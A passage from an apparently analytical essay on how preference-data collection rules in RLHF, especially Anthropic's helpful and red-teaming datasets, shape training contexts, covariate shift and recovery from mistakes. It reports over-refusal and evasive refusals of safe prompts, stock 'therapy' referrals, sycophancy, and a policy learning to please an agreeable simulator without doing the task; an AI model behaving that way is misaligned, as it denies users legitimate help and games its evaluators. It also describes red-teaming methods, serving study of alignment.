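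Part of this gap must be noise, because the outsiders also agreed poorly with one another. The ratings also covered whole conversations rather than choices at each turn. Still, the pattern fits a worker who keeps choosing the response that sounds most like her. Her next message then extends a conversation in that style, while an outside judge with different taste might have chosen another response and taken the conversation in a different direction.

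Agreement raises the same concern, because the claim under discussion may be the rater's own. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. The three datasets in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study only partially support the idea that authorship explains this preference. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and favoured agreement most on mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators, who often start from a ready-made prompt, did not favour it at all. But Anthropic's workers also wrote their own prompts, and agreement led by only 3.4 points among them, possibly because they were inventing requests for pay and had little personal stake in the answers. The datasets also differ in their candidate responses and instructions, so a direct test would have to show the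 same pairs to the person who wrote the prompt and to somebody else.

A person's taste may change with exposure to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if users come to like what they see, and developers retrain only on what users pick, an early advantage can grow until one kind of output dominates. This process runs over successive versions of a model, and it is unknown whether tastes change noticeably within a four-turn conversation.

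### What weakens the effect

Selection has little effect when the candidates are similar. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the improvement from picking among candidates is at least proportional to the variance of a measure of their quality, and that there is no improvement when all candidates are equally good. Selection can also have little effect on narrow questions, because a model gives few distinct answers to them. One of Beirami and colleagues' test prompts asks for the capital of France, and the standard formula greatly overstates the divergence for this reason.

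Choosing between two equally good responses can change the course of a single conversation. But across many conversations, the contexts follow the same distribution as they would without selection, because each response is chosen half the time.

Noisy raters weaken selection disproportionately. A rater who picks the better response 75% of the time in every pair, however close, has half a perfect rater's advantage over guessing. But the divergence per turn falls from 0.19 nats to 0.04, less than a quarter, because for modest skews the divergence grows roughly with the square of the advantage.

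A rater like this is not unusually careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. A rater with a 75% probability of picking her usual favourite each time would repeat her choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which lies between the two rates. These rates don't measure accuracy, since a rater could choose a response with a broken link both times.

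Some users steer the conversation themselves. The worker in the cake conversation asked about the size of her tin, the baking time and freezing, and she might have asked all three whatever the assistant said. If so, earlier choices didn't affect the topics of her later messages. The selected responses remain in the context and the KL divergence is as large as before, but much of it comes from differences in wording that don't affect the next comparison. An early choice has more influence when later requests depend on the previous answer, as they do when a user is editing a draft or fixing a program.

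Bai and colleagues provide limited evidence on how much later turns differ in practice. Their preference models predicted workers' choices somewhat better at the first exchange than afterwards, but accuracy was nearly constant from the second exchange on. If each round of selection had made the next pair of candidates harder to tell apart, accuracy should have kept falling. This doesn't rule out a gradual change in the contexts, because the models had been trained on conversations that also continued with the chosen response and may have adapted to the change.

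## Choosing the better or the worse response: Anthropic's two datasets

In both of Anthropic's datasets, conversations always continued with the response the worker chose, but Bai and colleagues asked for opposite choices. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful response, while workers on the red-teaming task, who attacked the model to find out how it fails, chose the more harmful one. The first batch contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all collected with the same early model.

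The reward model is trained to score the less harmful response higher, so the red-teaming dataset labels the response the worker passed over as the better one. The red-teaming data are therefore a large published example of conversations that continue from the response labeled worse. Bai and colleagues describe the helpfulness data as going "up" in desirability over a conversation and the red-teaming data as going "down".

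In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) continued each conversation with the more harmful response so that workers could fully trick and exploit the model. They give two reasons for showing two responses and asking for the more harmful one. It produces labelled pairs for training, and it gives the attacker two chances per turn to get a harmful response. If a model responds harmfully 10% of the time, two samples raise the chance of at least one harmful response to 19%. Continuing from that response then shows how much more harmful the model's responses can become.

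### What each rule leaves out

Suppose a worker asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One response names an app that supposedly does it. The other declines, explains why, and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. The worker chooses the first response, then asks why the app requires a login. Both of the next candidate responses follow an answer that agreed to help, so comparing them gives the reward model evidence about how to behave after such an answer.

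The dataset lacks the argument that the refusal would have caused. The worker might have insisted that the neighbour wouldn't mind, or lost his temper, and the model would have had to keep refusing while still being of some use. The cake conversation had the opposite gap, because it never reached the turn where the model corrects its arithmetic.

The earlier illustrative model, with a 30% chance of a bad response and a perfect rater, gives a sense of scale. At the third comparison, the context already contains two assistant responses:

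| Continued response | Both earlier responses good | One good, one bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Either, at random | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| The worse one | 24% | 50% | 26% |

Continuing with the worse response instead of a random one halves the share of conversations in which the assistant has behaved well throughout. The real red-teaming contexts may be worse than those in the bottom row, since a model that has just agreed to something harmful is probably more likely to agree again.

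### Refusals and referrals to therapy

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's trained policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness.

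Their evidence is two graphs. One shows the distribution of the reward model's scores over the responses in each dataset, and the other shows the policy's average score on held-out prompts of each kind as training progressed. These prompts still differ from the conversations people later have with the trained model. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's scores stayed within the range that the comparison data covered. On red-teaming prompts, they reached the upper tail of the distribution, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, so a higher score was weak evidence that a response was better.

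The difference arises because a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and the policy only has to recognise harmful requests to produce one. Helpfulness is harder to learn. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, because if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, a model that already refuses has little room to become less harmful.

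Bai and colleagues wanted a better response, in which the model explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They call such a model a "hostage negotiator". They argue that their procedure made this very hard to learn because workers chose the more harmful response, so beyond the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

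As a partial fix, Anthropic's researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers choose the best response, and they advise others who want to train harmless dialogue models to have users mostly continue the conversation with the more beneficial response.

### How much the continuation rule explains

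This advice is based on reasoning about the data, because Bai and colleagues did not train a model on red-teaming conversations that continued with the better response. It would also change both the question workers answer and the contexts they reach at the same time.

With two candidates, picking the more harmful response ranks them the same way as picking the less harmful one. The wording of the question matters more. A flat refusal and a patient explanation are both harmless, so a worker looking for harm has little reason to choose one over the other, and Anthropic dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. A worker asked for the best response would probably favour the explanation. Anthropic could have asked for the best response and still continued the conversation with the worse one.

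The continuation rule affects only the comparisons after the opening turn. Ganguli and colleagues count 17,739 attacks on the model that supplied the training comparisons for their harmlessness reward model. If those attacks produced the 42,000 comparisons, at most 42% come from opening turns, so the rule shaped the context of most of them. But the trained models were also evasive at the opening turn. One of Anthropic's later models, when asked who the most beautiful person is, replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters. Contexts missing from later turns can explain such an answer only indirectly, through how the model generalises.

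Weak candidates are another possible cause. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the responses that the released dataset records as the harmless winners, and sorted them into three groups:

| Winning response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

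If these conversations had continued with the winner, only about one in eight would have built on a response worth learning from. That figure is probably somewhat too low for a project that followed Anthropic's advice from the first turn, because some of the harmful winners come from contexts that the downward rule had already made worse. But if neither candidate contains an explanation, no continuation rule can supply one. Anthropic also collected almost all its red-teaming data with its earliest model. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons from improved systems but only 2,000 red-teaming ones, so few responses would have scored high on harmlessness under either rule.

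The reward model seems to have scored evasive responses favourably, which affected the responses workers saw even without reinforcement learning. In one of Ganguli and colleagues' systems, the reward model scored 16 drafts, and the worker saw only the two it scored as least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack, but the researchers had the impression that it stayed harmless by being evasive.

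Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older language models on the released data, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs. The models trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of safe prompts in a test of exaggerated caution, while those trained on both the helpfulness and red-teaming data refused between 16% and 34%. The models trained on both also refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, compared with at most 1.4% for the others. So the red-teaming data can cause over-refusal under a different training method, but this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the continuation rule from the effects of the labels, the weak candidates or the topics. Topics probably played some part. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt mentioned certain identity terms, such as religions and nationalities, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to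 23% in one model and from 26% to 21% in another, but rose slightly in the third.

Bai and colleagues' partial fix supports the same conclusion. They left every comparison unchanged and altered only the mix of prompts the policy was trained on. By adjusting the balance between the two goals, they could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive subject or models that nearly always engaged. How far a model avoids a subject therefore depends heavily on something other than the continuation rule. Explaining well why a request is harmful is a separate skill, and changing the balance doesn't supply examples of it.

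### Constitutional AI: new labels for old contexts

Later the same year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the evasiveness ultimately to the workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They add in a footnote that asking for the more harmful response may also have contributed. They also report that after an objectionable request, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. Training data with few conversations that move on from a refusal might cause this, but so might a language model's tendency to repeat the style of its previous replies.

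For this paper, Anthropic told workers that if two responses were about equally harmless, they should prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one to the more evasive one. These new instructions applied only to the tests that ranked finished models. The human preference data used for training was collected earlier, so the change penalised evasiveness in the rankings but did not train models to be less evasive. With the new instructions, the gap in harmlessness between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. The second model's harmlessness rating also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive. The workers in these tests came from a different company, which may account for some of the change.

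The paper's main contribution is a way to train for harmlessness without human labels of harm. A model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful responses, and a second model learns from the rewrites. The second model then writes pairs of responses, and an AI judge uses a short written principle to pick the better one in each pair. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections.

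*Constitutional AI* reused 42,496 human-written prompts from the earlier red-teaming work, many of them partial conversations that had been continued with the worse response. Anthropic removed most of the evasiveness while keeping these contexts and replacing the candidate responses and labels. This is probably the best evidence that the continuation rule was not the main cause of the evasiveness. It isn't a clean test, because a language model wrote another 140,335 of the red-teaming prompts, and Anthropic had also improved the underlying models.

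When Anthropic trained models for too long with the new method, they added stock phrases to most responses to red-teaming prompts, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This resembles the old problem of recommending therapy to anyone who complains, and it suggests that optimizing hard for a harmlessness score can produce canned responses whoever supplies the labels.

### Whether anyone has tested the advice

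No later project appears to have compared the two rules directly. Meta's safety data for Llama 2 probably come closest to following the advice, but Meta has no matching set of conversations that continued with the worse response, so the rule's effect can't be separated from the other differences between the two companies' projects.

Following the advice has drawbacks. Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in early versions of the experiment, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while also picking the least harmful response, which often led to errors in the data. Picking the least harmful response also makes the attacker's job harder, because a single good candidate is enough to undo the progress of an attack.

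DeepMind avoided the confusion by using separate tasks for attacking and judging. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* matches Anthropic's two modes to Sparrow's preference task and its adversarial task. *STAR* (2024) also kept the two separate, collecting 8,360 adversarial dialogues that averaged 16.4 turns and having other people rate them afterwards. Neither STAR nor Sparrow's adversarial task provides comparisons between responses during an attack.

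Other projects have changed the labels or the candidates instead. *BeaverTails* (2023) has people rank several responses to a single red-teaming prompt, so a continuation rule has no later turns to affect. In the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the rejected responses include needless refusals as well as harmful answers, so training penalises evasion directly. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which the assistant briefly explains what is wrong with the request, so the model learns some of the hostage negotiator's behaviour from written examples rather than from choices between two samples.

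*MUSE* (2025) keeps conversations in which an automated attack succeeded or came close, and pairs the model's response at that point with a safer rewrite. The preferred response need not be one the model offered, so the model can be trained towards a good response even after a conversation has gone wrong. The data doesn't include the user's next message, so it still doesn't show how a user would argue against a good refusal.

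Researchers could test the continuation rule's effect directly by asking every worker for the best response, then continuing half of the conversations with that response and half with the other. A simpler test could use Anthropic's released data to train one reward model on opening-turn comparisons and another on an equal number of later ones. If both models scored flat refusals equally highly, the continuation rule would be an unlikely explanation for the evasiveness. If only the later-turn model scored them highly, Bai and colleagues' diagnosis would look much stronger, although the difference could also come from what users ask in later turns.

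## Stored contexts and the conversations the trained model produces

Whichever response a worker keeps, the trained model will have to continue conversations containing its own earlier responses, and its training may give it little practice at this. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on the contexts of the stored comparisons. The policy wrote one response to each context, the reward model scored that response, and training moved on to another prompt. For the third turn of the cake conversation, the policy would see the worker's three messages and the two answers she had chosen, and would write only the answer about baking time, which would receive no reply.

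When people use the finished model, it has written every assistant turn in the context. A mismatch between these contexts and the ones used in training is called covariate shift. Anthropic's researchers planned to train later policies over several turns, but that requires a second model to write the user's side. In the meantime, they trained on 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model that was given about ten good human queries at a time. If the second group were mostly opening messages, as seems likely, around 70% or more of the prompts had no earlier assistant turn.

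### Four measures of the same progress

When the researchers compared snapshots of their final policies, saved at different points during training, the reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. To find out why, they measured the improvement in four ways and put all four on the Elo scale, a chess rating system on which a lead of 174 points means a 73% chance of winning.

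| Measure | Contexts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | Held-out stored conversations | Reward model, by average score |
| Score on live conversations | Workers' conversations with the snapshots | Reward model, by average score |
| Recomputed ranking | Workers' conversations with the snapshots | Reward model, picking a winner in each pair |
| Actual preference | Workers' conversations with the snapshots | Workers |

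Moving from stored to live conversations, with the same judge, accounted for a significant part of the gap. Bai and colleagues show this on a graph but give no percentage. Switching from the reward model's average scores to its picks made little difference. The rest of the gap came from disagreement between the reward model and the workers.

Workers chose the continued response in both the stored and the live conversations, so comparing the two doesn't measure the effect of the continuation rule. The main difference is that earlier models wrote the responses in the stored conversations, while the snapshots under test wrote those in the live ones. The workers' requests may also have changed.

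Sharing conversations between snapshots may also have exaggerated the shift. Each live conversation used two snapshots, so a weak one often continued from a stronger one's responses. This would make the improvement look smaller in live conversations even if each snapshot responded well in its own contexts.

The reward model's accuracy stayed steady after the first exchange, which suggests that longer contexts did not reduce it. But this test can't show how accurate the model would be in contexts that selection makes rare, because the test and training comparisons came from the same collection process, and workers had selected the contexts in both.

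In the earlier illustrative model, such a test would reveal little. With a 30% chance of a flawed response and a rater who is right on 75% of mixed pairs, about 7 in 1,000 fourth-turn contexts contain three flawed responses in a row. If the reward model were 50% accurate in those seven contexts and 70% accurate elsewhere, its overall accuracy at that turn would fall by about 0.15 percentage points. Without selection, about 27 in 1,000 contexts would contain three flawed responses in a row, and a researcher could at least collect enough of them to test separately.

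One test gives direct evidence that the reward models could fail on unfamiliar text, although it concerns responses rather than contexts. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections and paired it with an honest admission of not knowing. The reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this was because the models had been trained only on responses written by language models.

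### How errors can compound

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert's decisions, met this problem long before it arose for chatbots. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it stays in situations the expert would reach. After a mistake, it may land somewhere unfamiliar and, in the worst case, get every later step wrong. A mistake at the first of ten steps can spoil all ten, and a mistake at the second can spoil nine. Multiplying each of these counts by 1% and adding them up gives an average of up to 0.55 wrong steps out of ten, and up to 2.1 out of twenty. Doubling the number of steps, called the horizon, roughly quadruples this limit, so errors can grow with the square of the horizon.

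Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets it out, the program and the expert share control in each round $t$:

$$\pi_t = \beta(t)\,\pi^* + (1 - \beta(t))\,\hat{\pi}_t$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the program's, and $\beta(t)$ is the expert's share of control. The expert then labels the right action in every situation the two of them reached, and the program retrains on the labels from all rounds so far. Because the data include situations that the program's own mistakes led to, errors can grow linearly instead of quadratically. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

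Turn-by-turn preference collection resembles a round of DAgger in which the expert always keeps some control. The worker judges contexts that the model helped to create, but at every turn her choice keeps the worse response out of the conversation. In DAgger, the expert's share of control normally shrinks over the rounds, so the program increasingly encounters the results of its own errors. The worker also gives less information than DAgger's expert, because she can only choose between two drafts, and both may be wrong.

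Quadratic growth is a worst case, and the training method affects whether it can occur. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies programs trained to maximise the probability they assign to an expert's recorded decisions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program can represent that behaviour, the guarantee depends on the number of recorded runs and not on the horizon. Chat training doesn't fit this case well, since most messages have many good replies and RLHF by design moves the policy away from the model that wrote the stored conversations.

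### A bound for dialogue, and an experiment

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a quadratic bound for conversations. Suppose a conversation has $H$ turns and the reward at each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that produced the stored conversations and $\pi$ the trained one, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average distance between their response probabilities in stored contexts at turn $i$, counting from zero. The gap between the two policies' expected total rewards is then at most

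$$R_{\max}\,\bigl[\,H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\,\bigr]$$

A difference between the policies at one turn can change every later context, so it counts once for that turn and again for each remaining turn. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error at the start. A real student would point it out or become confused, and the conversation would move outside what the stored data cover. A tutor trained only on well-guided conversations hasn't learned how to recover.

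The bound is loose for language models. The distance $\varepsilon_i$ runs from 0 to 2, and a policy equivalent to a perfect choice between two samples from $\pi'$ would have a distance of 0.5 at each turn. For four turns, the bound would then be $5R_{\max}$, while the largest possible gap is $8R_{\max}$. By seven turns, the bound equals the largest possible gap, so it rules out nothing. The theorem also limits gains in reward over the old policy, which are the purpose of training, as well as losses. It shows how an early difference could grow, but only an experiment can show whether training on stored contexts does harm in practice.

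Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, to tutor a simulated student in maths and to help a simulated user edit documents. One version learned from stored contexts. Two others wrote every assistant turn in conversations with a user simulator. One simulator was an ordinary prompted model, and the researchers had calibrated the other by fine-tuning it on the user's side of earlier conversations.

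| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored contexts | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Own conversations, prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Own conversations, calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing score, BLEU, measures how much the wording overlaps with a target document. The clearest result is in maths, where training with the calibrated simulator scored 6.5 points higher than training on stored contexts. The corresponding gain in editing is smaller than the variation between the three runs. With the prompted simulator, editing became worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such simulators being too agreeable, so that a policy can learn to please them without doing the task. Their calibrated simulators learned from conversations produced by a larger language model, so it is unclear how closely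 they resemble people.

The experiment also changes two things at once. A policy that writes the whole conversation trains on contexts containing its own earlier turns, and it also learns how those turns affect the final result. Either change could explain the higher maths accuracy.

### Separating the context from the objective

An older study, *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), separates these two changes. It introduces a training method called REFUEL and tests it on Llama-3-8B-it, with Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user. The current policy holds a conversation of up to five turns. The program then returns to a random turn, has the policy write another response, and plays out the rest of the conversation from there. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

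Let $s$ be the shared context, $y$ and $y'$ the two responses, $r$ and $r'$ the final scores, and $\pi_t$ the current policy. The new policy $\pi$ is the one that minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves in one step. If the conversation after $y$ ended better than the one after $y'$, training makes $y$ more likely relative to $y'$. No rater has to pick which response to continue, because the simulated user replies to both.

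Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions that used stored contexts, trained only the last turn, or did both. The table below covers the four versions that share essentially the same update rule. It gives the share of 500 test conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one, judged at each turn:

| Contexts in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
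|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last only | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Policy's own | Last only | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Stored | Any | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Policy's own (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

The version in the top row has the best first turn, but by the fourth turn it has lost its advantage over the untrained model. Replacing stored contexts with the policy's own raises the fifth-turn win rate by 9.4 points when only the last turn is trained, and by 4.0 points when any turn can be trained. With last-turn training under two other update rules, the gain was 3.6 points each. The sampling error on each win rate is about two points, so the exact differences are unreliable, but all four comparisons favor the policy's own contexts.

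The objective also matters. Training any turn from stored contexts did about as well on average as training only the last turn from the policy's own contexts. When any turn was trained from the policy's own contexts, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter one at the fourth and fifth turns, despite trailing by 15 points at the first. These models are old, and newer ones may handle unfamiliar contexts better.

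In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues used the users' messages from stored conversations in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. When training covered only the last turn, replacing the stored assistant turns with the policy's own raised the win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% under one update rule and from 74.5% to 75.0% under another. These differences are well within the sampling error. When training could cover any turn, the same replacement raised the win rate from 78.6% to 82.8%, though with 500 test conversations, part of this gain could still be chance. This is the closest available test of contexts that workers had selected. But the users' messages were fixed in advance, so users could not complain about a bad answer or build on a good one, which would hide much of the effect of a changed history.

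### Who wrote the context and who selected it

A stored context from Anthropic's data differs from one in ordinary use because another model wrote the assistant's turns and a worker chose which of them to keep. REFUEL's main experiment varies which model writes the assistant's turns, with no rater choosing responses. Anthropic's four measures also mainly vary the model, but workers choose responses throughout. The experiment with fixed user messages changes both the model and the selection. To isolate the effect of the continuation rule, researchers would need two sets of contexts from the same model, one with selected responses and one without, and none of these studies includes both.

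Who wrote the stored responses probably matters more than which ones were chosen. A choice between two candidates moves the continued response by at most 0.19 nats per turn, or 0.58 nats over three turns. On Anthropic's data, Gao and colleagues' trained policies ended up about 16 to 18 nats from the starting model. Much of that distance may be harmless changes of wording, in which case the ratio overstates the practical difference. Selection could still matter a great deal in particular contexts, such as those that follow a mistake, even though it changes the average conversation little.

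### When selected contexts are the better match

Contexts built from chosen responses could resemble the trained policy's conversations more closely than unselected contexts from the original model would. They contain responses that people prefer, and RLHF trains the policy to write such responses.

Bai and colleagues' results support this. During training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They suggest the policy may be changing much as it would under rejection sampling, which keeps the best of several responses from the initial model. They very roughly judged their final policies to be about as good as the best of 64 samples, or better.

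Suppose a trained policy behaves exactly like the best of 64 samples, and that workers and the reward model rank responses in the same way. The mismatch at each turn can then be calculated for different continuation rules, as the KL divergence of the policy's responses from the responses kept in the stored conversations:

| Response kept in the stored conversation | Mismatch per turn (nats) |
|---|---|
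| The worse of two | 7.23 |
| One at random | 3.17 |
| The better of two | 2.50 |
| The best of four | 1.84 |
| The best of 16 | 0.64 |

Keeping the better of two responses removes about a fifth of the mismatch that a random choice would leave, and keeping the best of 16 removes about four fifths. Keeping the worse of two, as Anthropic's red-teaming workers did, more than doubles the mismatch. This is another reason for Bai and colleagues' advice to continue with the better response.

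The same holds for how often mistakes occur. If 30% of the original model's responses are flawed and 10% of the trained policy's are, unselected contexts contain three times as many flawed responses as the trained policy would produce. Selection by a perfect rater lowers the share to 9%, close to the trained policy's rate, while selection by the 75% rater lowers it to 19.5%. Some of the remaining flaws come from questions so hard that both candidate responses are flawed, and training may not fix those either.

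The argument holds only if training and selection favour the same things. If workers overlook a kind of mistake, their choices won't make it rarer in the contexts, and training may make it more common in the policy. A policy can also pick up habits that were rare in the original model, such as recommending therapy to anyone who complains. Those habits would seldom appear in the contexts, because workers chose between two responses from the original model.

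Both problems become more likely as training continues. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. After that point, part of the policy's apparent improvement was specific to one reward model, so the comparison with the best of several samples becomes less reliable.

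Developers may also want mistakes to be more common in training than in use. A model that makes a mistake in one conversation in fifty still has to handle the next turn well, but a representative sample would give it few examples to learn from. One way to provide more is to train the model on corrections of its own errors.

### Refreshing the contexts

Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting new conversations with newer models. In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues updated the policy and reward model roughly every week for about five weeks, and workers talked to the updated policies. The process added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming comparisons. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers gave workers several snapshots at the same time.

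They also tested whether the newer data helped. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and another learned from the same number split evenly between the first batch, the batch that used rejection sampling, and the weekly updates. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. But the newer data had better candidate responses as well as newer contexts, so the test doesn't show how much the contexts contributed. The final reward model's accuracy also fell from 74% on the first batch to 70% on the second and 67% on the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

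Meta followed a similar procedure for Llama 2. It gathered new preferences with the latest models before each round of training because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new model's responses. Meta trained one of the five versions only on samples from the previous version, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds. DAgger also keeps its old data, but those data include the program's mistakes.

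A newer model writes the contexts in each of these repeated rounds, but selection remains because Anthropic, and probably Meta, still continued conversations with the chosen response.

DeepMind refreshed Sparrow's contexts during reinforcement learning, which *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* contrasts with Anthropic's use of stored dialogues. The program draws an unfinished dialogue from a buffer, Sparrow writes the next message as either the user or the assistant, and the reward models score it. If the message is valid and its score is above a minimum, the program puts the longer dialogue back in the buffer, up to a limit of 12 messages. Sparrow therefore trains on dialogues that include its own earlier turns, without waiting for workers to produce new conversations.

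The minimum score adds a second round of selection. If the reward models scored the five-egg answer below the threshold, Sparrow would learn from the low score but never continue from that answer. The threshold can reject two bad responses, while a worker choosing between them has to keep one. It can also accept a bad answer that the reward models overrate. The same preference model scores the user's messages, so an irritable or confused reply may not reach the buffer either.

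DeepMind did not report a test of the buffer with and without the threshold. Some bad answers could still enter through the starting dialogues, which included conversations with people that the program had cut off at a random turn. Some of these conversations were adversarial, so Sparrow might have to continue from an answer that someone had provoked an earlier model into giving.

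## Whether conversations that went wrong are underrepresented

Conversations that went wrong might be less common in preference data than in ordinary use. Particular kinds might also be missing, such as those where nobody notices an error, the model repeats one, or the user has lost patience. It is also uncertain whether a shortage would make models worse at recovering from mistakes. These questions need separate answers because the evidence on each is different.

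No published study appears to have compared how common failure states are in a preference dataset with how common they are in ordinary use, though several studies measure one or the other.

### How often conversations go wrong

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two large public collections of conversations. WildChat mostly records people using ChatGPT for daily tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to evaluate models, and it includes more edge cases and ill-defined requests.

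WildChat is therefore the better guide to ordinary use. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found negative feedback on the previous response in 17% of them. 82% had no explicit feedback and 1% had positive feedback. If complaints were independent, 43% of conversations with three follow-up messages would include at least one complaint (1 − 0.83³).

For the LMSYS collection, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, annotated 223 conversations by hand. They found feedback in 77 of them, with 101 instances in total:

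| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Said the response was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Said the response was wrong and nothing more | 13 |
| Praised the response | 9 |

Complaints are only a rough guide to failures. Some WildChat users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Users also let many errors pass without comment. In 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset, annotators identified 48 chatbot errors but only 11 user messages that contained feedback.

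On the preference-data side, the closest measurement comes from Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the last response in both halves of all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's released dataset:

| Label | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% |

Picking randomly from each pair would give an unhelpful response 25.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the chosen responses. Selection therefore made unhelpful responses about 15% rarer and, by the same calculation, incoherent ones about 23% rarer. If turns were independent, 52% of three-response histories would contain an unhelpful response with selection, and 59% without it. By this measure, conversations that went wrong are only mildly underrepresented, far less than they would be with a perfect rater.

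The effect in the helpfulness data is probably larger than the pooled figures suggest. A little over a quarter of Anthropic's comparisons come from red-teaming, where conversations continued from the response that was not labeled "chosen". The "chosen" response is the less harmful one and often a refusal, which a judge may call unhelpful, and this would shrink the gap in the pooled figures. Random mistakes by GPT-4 Turbo would shrink it too.

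Comparisons that follow a complaint could number in the thousands even if they are a small share of the data. Anthropic's three batches contain 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, and roughly three quarters of them follow an earlier exchange. If workers complained as often as WildChat's users, about 15,000 comparisons would directly follow a complaint. If they complained a fifth as often, about 3,000 would.

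Researchers could replace this guess with a count. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote a prompt that has a language model find and classify user feedback, and the same prompt would work on the workers' messages in Anthropic's data. In their test, the model found only 58 of 101 hand-annotated instances and raised 76 false alarms, so comparing Anthropic's data with WildChat would require a hand-checked sample from each.

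Researchers could also match each context to the earlier comparison that produced it. For the helpfulness data, this would show the quality of the continued response and of the rejected response at each turn. If an assistant response in a context has no matching comparison in the release, the worker may have expressed only the weakest preference. Counting these missing comparisons would give a rough idea of how often conversations included a turn where neither response was clearly preferred.

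### How failures get into the data

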